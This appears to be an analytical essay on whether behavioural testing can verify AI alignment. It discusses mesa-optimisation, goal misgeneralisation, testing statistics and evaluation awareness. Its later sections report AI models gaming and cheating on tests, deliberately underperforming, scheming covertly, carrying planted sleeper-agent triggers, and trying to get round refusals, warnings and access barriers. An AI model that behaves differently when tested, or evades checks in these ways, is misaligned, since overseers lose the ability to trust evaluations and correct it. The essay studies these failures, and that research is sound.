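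They use the example to introduce a distinction between what a search optimised a system for and what the system itself optimises. A bottle cap keeps water in because someone designed it to, but nothing inside the cap is looking for ways to keep water in. An optimiser, as they define it, searches through possible actions or plans for the ones that do best by a goal represented inside it. Training is a search, and it may produce a network that carries out a search of its own. They call this "mesa-optimization", and it is also known as learned optimisation. If the network always finds the best behaviour for its own goal, the relation between the two searches is

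$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\pi_\theta$ for the behaviour they produce. On the left, training selects the weights whose behaviour gets the best average score on the makers' objective, $O_{\text{base}}$. On the right, the network selects the behaviour that best serves its own goal, $O_{\text{mesa}}$. The network's goal doesn't appear on the left, so training can change it only through the behaviour it leads to.

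Suppose that pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, that nothing else turns it on, and that the makers reward light. A network whose goal is light will press the button as often as it can, and so will a network whose goal is pressing buttons. The training data contain enough information to identify the right goal, because the reward always comes with the light, ten seconds after the press. But the two networks behave identically and get the same score, so this information may not affect which one the search selects.

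A system may even behave well because it is mistaken. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose goal is to reduce the amount of stuff in existence, and that believes cleaning up dirt destroys it. The robot will clean well until it learns that the dirt still exists.

All this was theory in 2019. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the conditions under which training produces an inner search were very poorly understood. They added in a footnote that they didn't expect their analogy with evolution to survive intense scrutiny. They meant it as an illustration and, to some extent, a proof that an inner search can exist.

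### The agent that ran past the coin

Experiments followed within two years. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained neural networks to play simple video games and then changed one feature of each game. They were looking for goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but scores badly because it acts as if it had a different goal. This can happen even if the agent does no inner search.

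| Game | In training | In the changed game | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the right-hand end | The coin is in a random place | Ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the top right corner | The cheese is in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | The target is a yellow line | There is a red line and a yellow gem | Usually went for the gem (89% of the time) |
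| Keys and chests | Chests outnumber keys two to one, and only opening a chest earns a reward | Keys outnumber chests two to one | Went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest |

It isn't obvious that the agent in the maze with the line made a mistake, because its training didn't determine whether the colour or the shape mattered. Only its makers could say which they had meant.

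A success rate can hide this kind of failure, because an agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level will often hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper about a possible remedy, describes an agent trained on 100,000 levels that still got the coin in 59.13% of levels when it could be anywhere. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent kept going to the right after missing it, which suggests that it wasn't trying to get the coin. Someone who saw only the 59.13% figure might think that it was trying and often failing.

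Langosco and colleagues also tried to determine what goal the CoinRun agent had learned. One part of the agent chose its moves, and another, the critic, estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimates were highest by the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. The researchers then made the wall passable. If the agent had been seeking the wall, it should have stopped there or come back, but it reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, so even a correct reading of the critic would have led to a wrong prediction of what the agent would do.

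Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. In the maze experiment, the agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area. In each case, the researchers knew in advance which coincidence they had to remove.

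### Is evolution a good model for training?

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose think that people infer far too much from evolution and from counts of possible goals. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead, as human abilities did. The animals of one generation go through many billions of steps of learning during their lives. Nearly all of that learning is lost when they die, though young animals can copy some of it from their parents, and reproduction only slightly changes the mix of traits in the next generation. In AI training, each step changes the weights that produce the behaviour, and the next step builds on the result.

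The difference affects goals as well as abilities. Evolution could shape desires only by changing the genes from which brains grow, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight directly. Pope says in a forum comment that this is what he and Belrose mean when they call AIs "white boxes". Their claim is about how well the training method controls the system, and it would be true even if nobody could read the weights. The weights can also be inspected, but whether anyone can learn enough from them is a separate question.

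Developers also choose the training data, so when an AI misbehaves, they can add examples of what it should have done. Nobody arranged the ancestral environment in this way to make people value their genes. Gyges adds in *Counting Arguments and AI* that current methods need huge amounts of data, most of it from people. A language model's training data includes many descriptions of what people want and why, whereas early humans couldn't have known about genes.

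The separate objection to counting concerns arguments much like the one about the doorkeeper. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) criticizes a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith on "schemers", AIs that pretend to share people's aims while planning to gain power. One argument for expecting schemers is that they could have almost any goal, while an AI that isn't scheming must have a benign one, so there are more ways to be a schemer.

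Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks in general should fail on new data. There are far more ways to fit a set of training photographs and fail on new ones than to fit them and succeed, yet trained networks usually do well on new photographs. Gyges compares such counts to the creationist argument that chance could never assemble a working protein. Evolution could reach new proteins by small changes to old ones, so it never had to find one in a single random draw. The proteins that let people see red and green, for instance, are about 96% alike.

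Both objections are relevant to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in their 2025 book. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that they support their central thesis with an analogy to natural selection and offer no theory that data could refute.

Defenders of counting can point out that, in the general form given in *Counting arguments in AI safety*, the conclusion holds only "absent any strong reason" to expect the rarer outcome. The doorkeeper is an example, since the odds changed completely once the search favoured simple rules. But this means the count can't settle the question until someone finds out what the search favours, which is largely Belrose and Pope's point.

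Their comparison with photographs has a weakness. Researchers know that networks do well on new photographs because they have tested this for decades and dropped the methods that did badly. They have no such experience with goals that stay hidden during testing. New photographs of the same kind are also an easier test than changed circumstances. The CoinRun agent did well on new levels like those it had trained on, and went wrong only when the researchers moved the coin.

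*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, because any case that people could fully explain would stop counting as evidence about others. A commenter replies that two situations can look alike but have entirely different causes, in which case the outcome of one is no guide to the other. That seems right, and it suggests comparing causes one at a time. Human evolution and AI training both select for behaviour in a limited range of situations, but they differ in how directly they shape the mind and in whether anyone chose the situations for a purpose.

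CoinRun helps to show which of these matters more, because the agent had all the advantages that Pope lists. Gradient descent adjusted its weights directly, and the researchers controlled its data completely. The agent still learned to run to the right, because in its training levels that scored as well as seeking the coin. Gradient descent uses the score to adjust the weights, so direct control of the weights doesn't help when both behaviors score the same. Choosing the data does help, as moving the coin in 2% of levels showed.

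CoinRun is limited evidence, however, because the agent was small and started with no information about what coins are for. A language model trained on human writing has far more information to draw on, which may well make the intended goal one of the easier ones for it to learn.

The claim that search can reward the wrong goal doesn't depend on evolution or on counting possible goals, and the objections don't refute it. They do undercut the much stronger claim that training will almost certainly produce a bad goal, because neither the human case nor a count of possible goals shows that. But the weaker claim is enough to cause problems for verification. Anyone who vouches for a search-built system because it behaves well needs a reason to think that the search favoured the right goal over others that would have scored as well. The CoinRun researchers could check this by moving the coin, because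 they knew that its position was a coincidence. To do the same, the makers of a general AI would have to know which coincidences in their own data matter.

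## How much can testing prove about a system nobody understands?

Makers who don't know which coincidences matter can still test the system in many situations and count the failures. They can then use simple arithmetic to work out how much they have learned.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a hospital robot hands out pills and makes no mistakes in 300 test rounds. It may be perfect. But a robot that makes a mistake in 1% of rounds would also get through 300 rounds without one about 5% of the time, so the test barely rules that robot out. In general, if a system fails with probability $p$ at each use and the tests are independent, the chance of $n$ clean tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, statisticians reject any failure rate that would have produced the clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the one for which

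$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small.

Three million tests without a failure put the failure rate below about one in a million. That is enough for a pill robot, but a system used a billion times could still fail about 1,000 times at that rate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that language models answer billions of queries a day.

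The 95% confidence describes the testing method, not the probability that this particular robot is good enough. To get that probability, the tester has to say what she believed before the tests. If she thought every failure rate was equally likely, then after a million clean tests she should give only about even odds that the next million uses will be clean. If she had good reasons to expect a reliable robot, she could be more confident, but they would have to come from somewhere other than the tests.

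The $3/n$ bound also requires someone to notice every failure, which is easy with pills and much harder with an AI that gives subtly bad advice. The tests must be representative too, meaning they resemble real use in everything that affects the system's behaviour. An evaluation-aware system breaks this requirement no matter how many tests it takes.

### Reliability that nobody has time to test

Aviation engineers faced this limit on testing decades ago, with software that was not trying to pass its tests. Some safety-critical systems had to fail less than once in a billion hours, a requirement that prompted a well-known paper on the subject, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. By the $3/n$ rule, demonstrating such a rate would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would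 cut this to 340 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli looked for ways around the problem and found none. One candidate, the reliability growth model, tracks how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults and projects the trend forward, but it also needs far too much testing.

Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But separate teams may make the same mistake, perhaps because the same part of the job is hard for everyone. Nobody can test whether failures are independent at such low rates without the enormous trials that voting was meant to avoid. Having several AIs check one another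 raises the same difficulty, especially if they learned from much the same data.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They point out that the requirements for critical software often lie near or beyond what engineers can achieve, and that demonstrating success is more often the obstacle than achieving it. A program may be good enough without anyone being able to show it. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that people can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest". The international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that testing can hardly demonstrate the very highest levels, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

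Aeroplanes flew despite these limits on testing, but justifying a claim of one failure in a billion hours takes more than a test record. For ordinary software, knowledge of the design can be part of the justification. We know much less about the design of systems built by search. The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) that critical tasks need failure rates of around one in 100 million hours, and that nobody can currently achieve this with AI components.

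### Forecasting failures before they happen

Counting failures wastes some information, because a near miss and a perfectly safe answer both count as passes. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found a way to use the near misses.

A language model's output is partly random, so the same query can get a refusal nine times and a dangerous answer the tenth. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a bad answer to a given query its elicitation probability. They estimate it by asking the same query many times or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular bad answer. A few queries often account for much of the risk, so the researchers studied how the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of queries.

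Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. Jones and colleagues found that it often follows a power law:

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

The constants $C$ and $k$ depend on the model and the behaviour. Suppose $-\ln Q$ halves whenever $n$ grows tenfold. A developer who tests 1,000 queries might then see the first two rows below and forecast the others.

| Risk reached by one query in | $-\ln Q$ | Chance of a bad answer |
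|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2 | 1 in 7 |

If the developer had run each of the 1,000 queries on the model once, she would almost certainly have seen no failures. She can infer from the trend in the near misses that a much larger group of users will probably find a query that makes the model fail.

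Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to the ten riskiest queries in a small sample and compared the forecast with the results from a much larger one. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72% across all their sample sizes. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries underestimated it 72% of the time. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they give developers false reassurance.

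Jones and colleagues also gave a model 100,000 different sets of background instructions, such as to act as a business or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 in the harder cases, where no instructions in the small sample had made the bad choice the more likely one. They caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does when it can act freely.

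This improves on the $3/n$ rule and requires no understanding of the mechanism. But the forecasts cover more queries of the same kind, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the queries change. The extrapolation also works only if the risk rises fairly smoothly from the ordinary queries to the worst ones. If a system behaved badly only when it saw a sign that the test was over, its near misses would show no trend towards that behaviour, and a developer who fitted her line to ten harmless queries would forecast no harm.

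### A lock with a trillion combinations

A combination lock is the clearest example of a system with no near misses. Suppose a box has ten buttons and opens only after the right sequence of 12 presses, and nothing else it does gives any hint of the combination. There are $10^{12}$ possible sequences, so a tester who tries 1,000 a second will need about 32 years to try them all. If the sequence were 30 presses long, trying them all at a billion a second would take about 30 trillion years.

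A statistician who pressed buttons at random on a locked box could correctly report that it almost never opens, even though the owner, who knows the combination, can open it every time. Similarly, a low failure rate on random inputs is weak evidence of how a system will behave on inputs that somebody has chosen, or in a rare situation that will eventually occur.

Locks like this have long appeared in the theory of black boxes. In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore studied machines that have a fixed number of internal states and move between them as inputs arrive. The lock is one of these machines, and it needs 13 states because it only has to remember how many correct buttons someone has pressed so far, from none to 12. Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, some different machine would have given the same results. No amount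 of button-pressing can therefore identify a box if the tester knows nothing else about it.

Testing can, however, prove that a black box meets an exact requirement if the tester knows the largest number of states the box could have. Doron Peled, Moshe Vardi and Mihalis Yannakakis showed how in *Black Box Checking* (1999). A requirement might be that a lift never moves with its doors open. The limit on states lets the tester work out how long the input sequences need to be and try enough of them to be certain. The time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of states, because the box might work like a combination lock and break the requirement only after one exact sequence of inputs.

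This is a proof from behaviour, so it is an exception to the claim that behaviour alone can't verify anything. But the limit on the number of states is a fact about the inside of the box, which the tester can't learn by pressing buttons. Someone who wrongly believes that a lock has at most 13 states will try every sequence of 12, find nothing, and certify a lock whose combination has 13 places.

A computer's memory limits how many states it can have, but the limit is too high to help a tester. Each bit of memory doubles the number of possible states, so one kilobyte allows a number of states with more than 2,400 digits. A box needs far less memory than that to hide bad behaviour, since a 30-bit counter is enough for it to behave perfectly for its first billion inputs and then change. If an AI can save notes to a file or learn from its users, the tester also can't assume they know where all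 its memory is.

A researcher who has a network's full description can try to prove things about it instead of treating it as a black box. Even then, there may be too many cases to check.

### One behaviour, two goals

Nobody can test a system in every situation, so people hope to infer its goals from a sample of its behaviour and use them to predict the rest. We do this with each other too. A man who has seen his neighbour return three lost wallets expects her to return a fourth.

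In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what this kind of inference depends on. They had in mind machines that learn what people want by watching them, but the mathematics applies equally to people watching a machine. They divide an agent into two parts. A reward function $R$ gives a score to each action in each situation. A planner $p$ turns the reward function into a policy, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. An observer sees the policy and wants to recover $R$.

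Consider a woman who plays strong chess. The natural explanation is that she wants to win and is good at choosing moves. But she might want to lose and be so consistently wrong about how to do it that she always picks the winning move. Every game she plays will fit both explanations. In symbols, if $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

There are more candidates than these two. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because they can choose a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is.

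A preference for simple explanations does little to rule out the would-be loser, though it did rescue the doorkeeper's tests. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and the would-be loser needs only two extra minus signs. Some absurd explanations are simpler still, such as that the woman wants nothing and happens to have a planner that outputs exactly these moves. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, though they don't prove, that a sensible account of a person's wishes and errors is more complicated than these, because it has to describe all the ways in which people are irrational. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, and there is no settled definition of "reasonable".

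The two chess players make the same moves in every possible game, including games that nobody has watched, so the difference between them doesn't matter if we care only about what a system does. It matters once someone changes part of the system. A coach who corrected mistaken beliefs about which moves lose would find nothing to correct in the first player, but would cause the second to start losing. Developers often improve an AI's planning, and they would like to know what goal the better planning will serve.

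People judge each other's wishes fairly well, so they must rely on more than observation and a preference for simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call the extra beliefs "normative assumptions" and hope that a small number will be enough. The most common one is that the agent usually does what serves its goal and makes mistakes at random. That's reasonable for a chess player who is trying to win. But a capable system under test may have a reason to do badly on purpose. If it passes up a chance to steal a password, the tester can't tell whether it didn't want the password, didn't notice the chance, or noticed that it was being tested.

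### A driving test for values

A very short test is enough if the assumptions about the planner are strong enough. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) set out to design something like a driving test that anyone could give to any robot to check whether it shares the tester's values. They count a robot as exactly aligned if its behaviour in every situation is the best possible by the tester's reward function.

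They assume that the robot is rational, so that it always does what is best by its own reward function. They also assume that the robot and the tester score the world by the same list of features and differ only in how much weight they give to each:

$$R(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + w_2\phi_2(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s)$$

Here $\phi_1(s)$ to $\phi_k(s)$ describe the situation $s$, and the weights $w$ are the values.

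One of their examples is a robot on a small island, represented as a grid. The robot gains 50 points for reaching the green square, and loses one point for each white square it crosses and 50 for each blue square, which is water. The tester shows the robot two routes and asks which it prefers. If it prefers route B to route A, then B has the higher total under the weights the robot gives the squares, which rules out every set of weights that would favour A. Two such questions are enough in this example. One checks that the robot would rather reach the green square than wander over more white ones, and the other that it would rather cross white squares than blue. Any rational robot that gets both right will take a best route from every square, even if its weights differ from the tester's. Doubling all the weights, for example, wouldn't change any of its choices.

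This proof covers situations that nobody tested, and the tester gets it without seeing any of the robot's code. Brown and colleagues go further and show that a tester can use two specially built environments to verify approximate alignment across an infinite family of others. She must be able to build any environment she likes and see everything the robot would do in each of the two.

Real people can't write down their reward functions, so Brown and colleagues also tried a version for a simulated car in which the tester first answers questions about their preferences and software then writes the test. With a simulated tester, one test of six questions classified every robot correctly. A small pilot with real people's preferences produced a test that was right 72% of the time.

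The conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumptions, as another of their results shows. If the tester can only watch what the robot does, and assumes nothing about how it chooses, no finite number of observations can establish exact alignment, even in a tiny world. For example, a robot that acts partly at random and chooses correctly 99.9% of the time would pass a test of 1,000 choices about 37% of the time.

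A capable AI might well be rational, but if it knew it was being tested, its rationality would weaken the test. In Brown and colleagues' mathematics, the robot's answers reveal its preferences. For a real system, answering is also an action with consequences. If the right answers lead to its release and the wrong ones to retraining, a rational system that prefers release will give the right answers whatever else it wants.

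The shared list of features is a second weak point. Brown and colleagues note that the features can be very complicated and a network could learn them, so the assumption isn't as narrow as the island makes it look. But if the system's list includes a feature the tester left out, such as whether anyone is watching, she won't think to ask about it.

### When the test gives itself away

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) includes the possibility of test-awareness in its mathematics from the start. One example is a grid with a goal and fatal lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, a blue guardrail surrounds the bridge across the lava, but in real use the guardrails are there only half the time. A careful agent avoids the lava either way. A second agent is just as careful when it sees guardrails, but takes a risky short cut when it doesn't.

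Across 100,000 simulated test runs, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second agent 0.008%. In simulated real use, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the second agent 48.381%. A large, clean test record can therefore be badly misleading. Santos-Grueiro wrote both rules by hand, so these figures don't show how often training produces an agent like the second.

The general version starts with a set of hypotheses about the system. Each hypothesis $\theta$ implies a policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, z)$, which is the probability that the system takes action $a$ after a history $h$ of inputs and actions, given a signal $z$. The signal is anything the system can observe that correlates with being tested, such as the guardrails. In an evaluation-aware system, the policy depends on $z$, much as Ofria's digital organisms reacted to their test inputs.

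The theorem makes three assumptions. The evaluator sees only a finite set of histories. The possible policies include some that depend on the signal. And two hypotheses, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, agree on all the tested histories, under every signal that occurs in the tests, but differ elsewhere. It follows that every possible set of test results $D$ is equally likely under both:

$$P_\theta(D) = P_{\theta'}(D)$$

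No analysis of the results can then distinguish the two hypotheses. The proof multiplies the probabilities of the system's actions at each step, and these are the same for $\theta$ and $\theta'$, so the products are too.

The third assumption nearly contains the conclusion, so a sceptic may feel that the theorem proves very little. The doorkeeper's 1,024 passing rules already showed that finite tests leave many candidates, even without a signal. The signal matters when the evaluator adds more tests. Ordinary gaps shrink as tests become more varied, but if every new test carries the same signal, the second agent will behave well in all of them, and the evaluator could run tests for ever without learning about the short cut.

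Santos-Grueiro also built a working example by training a small open language model from Meta to give one of two harmless labels, depending on whether its instructions said it was being evaluated. On new prompts with the familiar instructions, the model chose the intended label every time. So a real language model can have a policy that depends on the signal, and such a policy is easy to produce on purpose.

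The model did much worse when the instructions kept their meaning but used different words. It gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, and in two thirds of cases it gave neither label. When it gave one, it almost always gave the label meant for evaluation, even if the instructions described real use. It had apparently learned to react to specific phrases and had little grasp of the difference between a test and real use. Santos-Grueiro takes the drop as further evidence that we can learn little about the underlying policy from test results. The drop also shows that this particular switch was fragile, and that an evaluator who varied the wording would have noticed something odd.

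Santos-Grueiro argues that the example rebuts the expectation that training will favour simple policies with no such switch. That seems too strong. The researcher rewarded the switch directly, so the experiment shows that training will produce one under that reward. It doesn't show whether ordinary training, which has no such reward, also tends to produce one.

The same paper points to a remedy. A system can behave differently in tests only as far as it can tell them from real use, and Santos-Grueiro turns this into a limit based on how much information the signal carries. The idea is easier to see with a guessing game. Suppose that half of a pile of inputs come from tests and half from real use, and that the best possible guesser, seeing everything the system sees, would be right with probability $g$. The probability of any given behaviour can then differ between tests and use by at most

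$$2g - 1$$

If the guesser can do no better than a coin toss, $g$ is one half and the system must behave the same way in tests and in use. A tester can therefore get a guarantee about behaviour in use by making the tests realistic enough, again without understanding the system.

But the tests must be extremely realistic. If the guesser is right 51% of the time, behaviour can differ by two percentage points, which is 20 million cases in a billion. To keep the difference below one in a million, the guesser can be right at most 50.00005% of the time. Nobody can establish that by asking the system whether it has noticed anything, since a system that behaves differently under test might also answer differently.

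Realistic tests are also hardest to build for the most dangerous behavior. A developer can build a convincing copy of an ordinary office task because the real task is cheap to run and harmless. But she can't safely give an untrusted system a real chance to take control of the computers it runs on, so she has to fake one, and a capable system may spot the fake.

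## What have tests of today's AI systems caught and missed?

A system that can recognise a test might behave well in every test and badly afterwards. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues reported that they had deliberately trained language models to behave normally until they met a particular trigger, such as a date, and then behave badly. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that this behaviour could survive their attempts to remove it with standard safety training, including example answers to imitate, rewards based on people's ratings, and adversarial training, which provokes a model into misbehaving and then penalises it. Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising their trigger, so they looked safe under evaluation but still had the fault.

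These "sleeper agents" show that safety training can fail without the developer noticing. But the researchers put the fault in deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training creates such faults. In September 2025, OpenAI said it had no evidence that any leading model in public use could suddenly "flip a switch" and start scheming in a seriously harmful way. But researchers have since learned that models can become sensitive to tests without anyone training them to be.

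### Awareness that nobody planted

That statement comes from OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), which describes a joint study with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Nobody can observe a hidden agenda directly, so the researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They then trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a set of principles against scheming and reason about them before acting. Across a range of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

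That is roughly a thirtyfold improvement, although rare but serious failures remained. OpenAI warned that the models might have become better at noticing when they were being tested, which would make the improvement look larger than it was.

In a post that OpenAI published in March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya traced this noticing back through o3's training. They examined a stretch of training that was meant to improve o3's abilities and came before any safety training. At the start of this stretch, in 2% of its attempts at alignment tests, o3 wrote in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) that it seemed to be in such a test. By the end it did so in 20.6%, although the training had included no alignment tests. It never did so in tests of ability.

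Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" more broadly for reasoning about how somebody might grade or monitor the work. Metagaming also increased in tests of ability, and it depended on what the model stood to gain. In one version of a test, researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that too high a score would block its deployment. In another version, too low a score would block it. As training went on, the model reasoned more about the evaluation in the first version but not in the second. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suspect that metagaming helps a model score well on many kinds of task. If so, a search that keeps whatever scores well would tend to favour it.

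Later safety training had uneven effects. In a test that gives the model a motive to falsify a log, misconduct had fallen from 95.2% to 0.7% and metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7% by the time OpenAI released o3. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to stop writing its calculations down. In another test, which sets an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

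Newer models notice tests more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, called out its testers or refused to answer about 13% of the time, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. A year later, Apollo found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of its samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, Forkast reports. OpenAI saw still more signs in GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the safety report quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

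Those figures don't form a single trend, because the testers used different tests and counted different things. Anthropic's automated audits provide a more consistent series. They score each transcript for signs in the model's internals that awareness of a test affected a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), gives the share of transcripts above Anthropic's threshold: 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5, and 43% for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026.

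The same post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The criticism is fair, because even if awareness affected a choice in 43% of transcripts, a reader still doesn't know whether the test results make the model look better or worse than it is.

### Better or worse under test?

The usual worry is that they are too flattering. Sonnet 4.5 generally behaved unusually well after recognising a test, and Anthropic could not rule out that this accounted for some of its low deception rate. (Experiments that altered the model's internals suggested that awareness explained part of its improvement over earlier models, but not all of it.)

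A small outside experiment found a larger effect in a newer model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line in the instructions saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, which shares an underlying model with Mythos 5.2, took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the line made almost no difference (57% without it and 53% with it). The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

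The author had first run a wider set of tests, in which Fable 5.2 seemed almost unbelievably honest. An automatic grader marked some runs as cheating, but the author skimmed the model's explanations, assumed the grader was wrong, and nearly dismissed the finding. On a closer look, the author found that the grader was right and the model had misdescribed its own solutions.

OpenAI has found the opposite effect. Its researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen studied a test of whether models respect warnings, such as a message that denies access to a file. They compared six models' test results with their behaviour in similar real cases from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models wrote that they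 were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

The likely explanation is that the models often guessed wrong about what the test was for. They respected the warning in 61.3% of the attempts where they correctly identified the aim, but in only 22.8% of those where they assumed the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and that six models is a small sample.

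So a developer who knows that a model recognises tests can't correct for this by assuming that it behaves a little worse in use. It could behave better or worse, depending on what it takes the test to be. The scores were still useful for choosing between models. OpenAI's December 2026 post *How we measure alignment* notes that the models that did better in this test also tended to do better in real use.

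### Three measurements of one model

Tests of ability should be easier to interpret, since a programming task usually has a right answer. METR, a research organisation, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how many hours a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR uses over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

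In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. The estimate depended on how METR treated these attempts.

| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
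|---|---|---|
| As failure (its normal rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure |

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. Leaving out the attempts with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative. Scoring those attempts as failures assumes the model could not have solved the tasks honestly, which nobody knows. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, and judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

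Besides cheating, OpenAI lists other problems that can spoil a measurement: refusals that hide what a model can do, tasks whose answers were in the training data, tasks that nobody could solve, and models that notice the evaluation and deliberately underperform. This last problem, known as sandbagging, is especially awkward in tests of dangerous abilities, because developers hope for a low score.

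### What the tests caught

Tests have nonetheless found many faults. Companies publish the results in documents called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares Astra with Sol on several new tests. The rates below are shares of attempts that failed.

| Situation | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automatic reviewer has refused a request | Trying to get the action done anyway | 5% | 0% |
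| The model meets a warning or an access barrier | Looking for a way round it | 64% | 19% |
| A very hard hacking exercise has planted targets nearby | Attacking targets outside the exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| A message board contains improper instructions | Following them | 52% | 0% |
| Office tasks leave room for harmful mistakes | Causing harm, such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |

Ordinary behavioural tests found serious faults in Sol. The rates don't show how often either model misbehaves for customers, because OpenAI chose these situations for their difficulty and switched off the safeguards that normally surround the models. OpenAI built the first two tests after it finished training Astra, so it could not have trained Astra to pass them.

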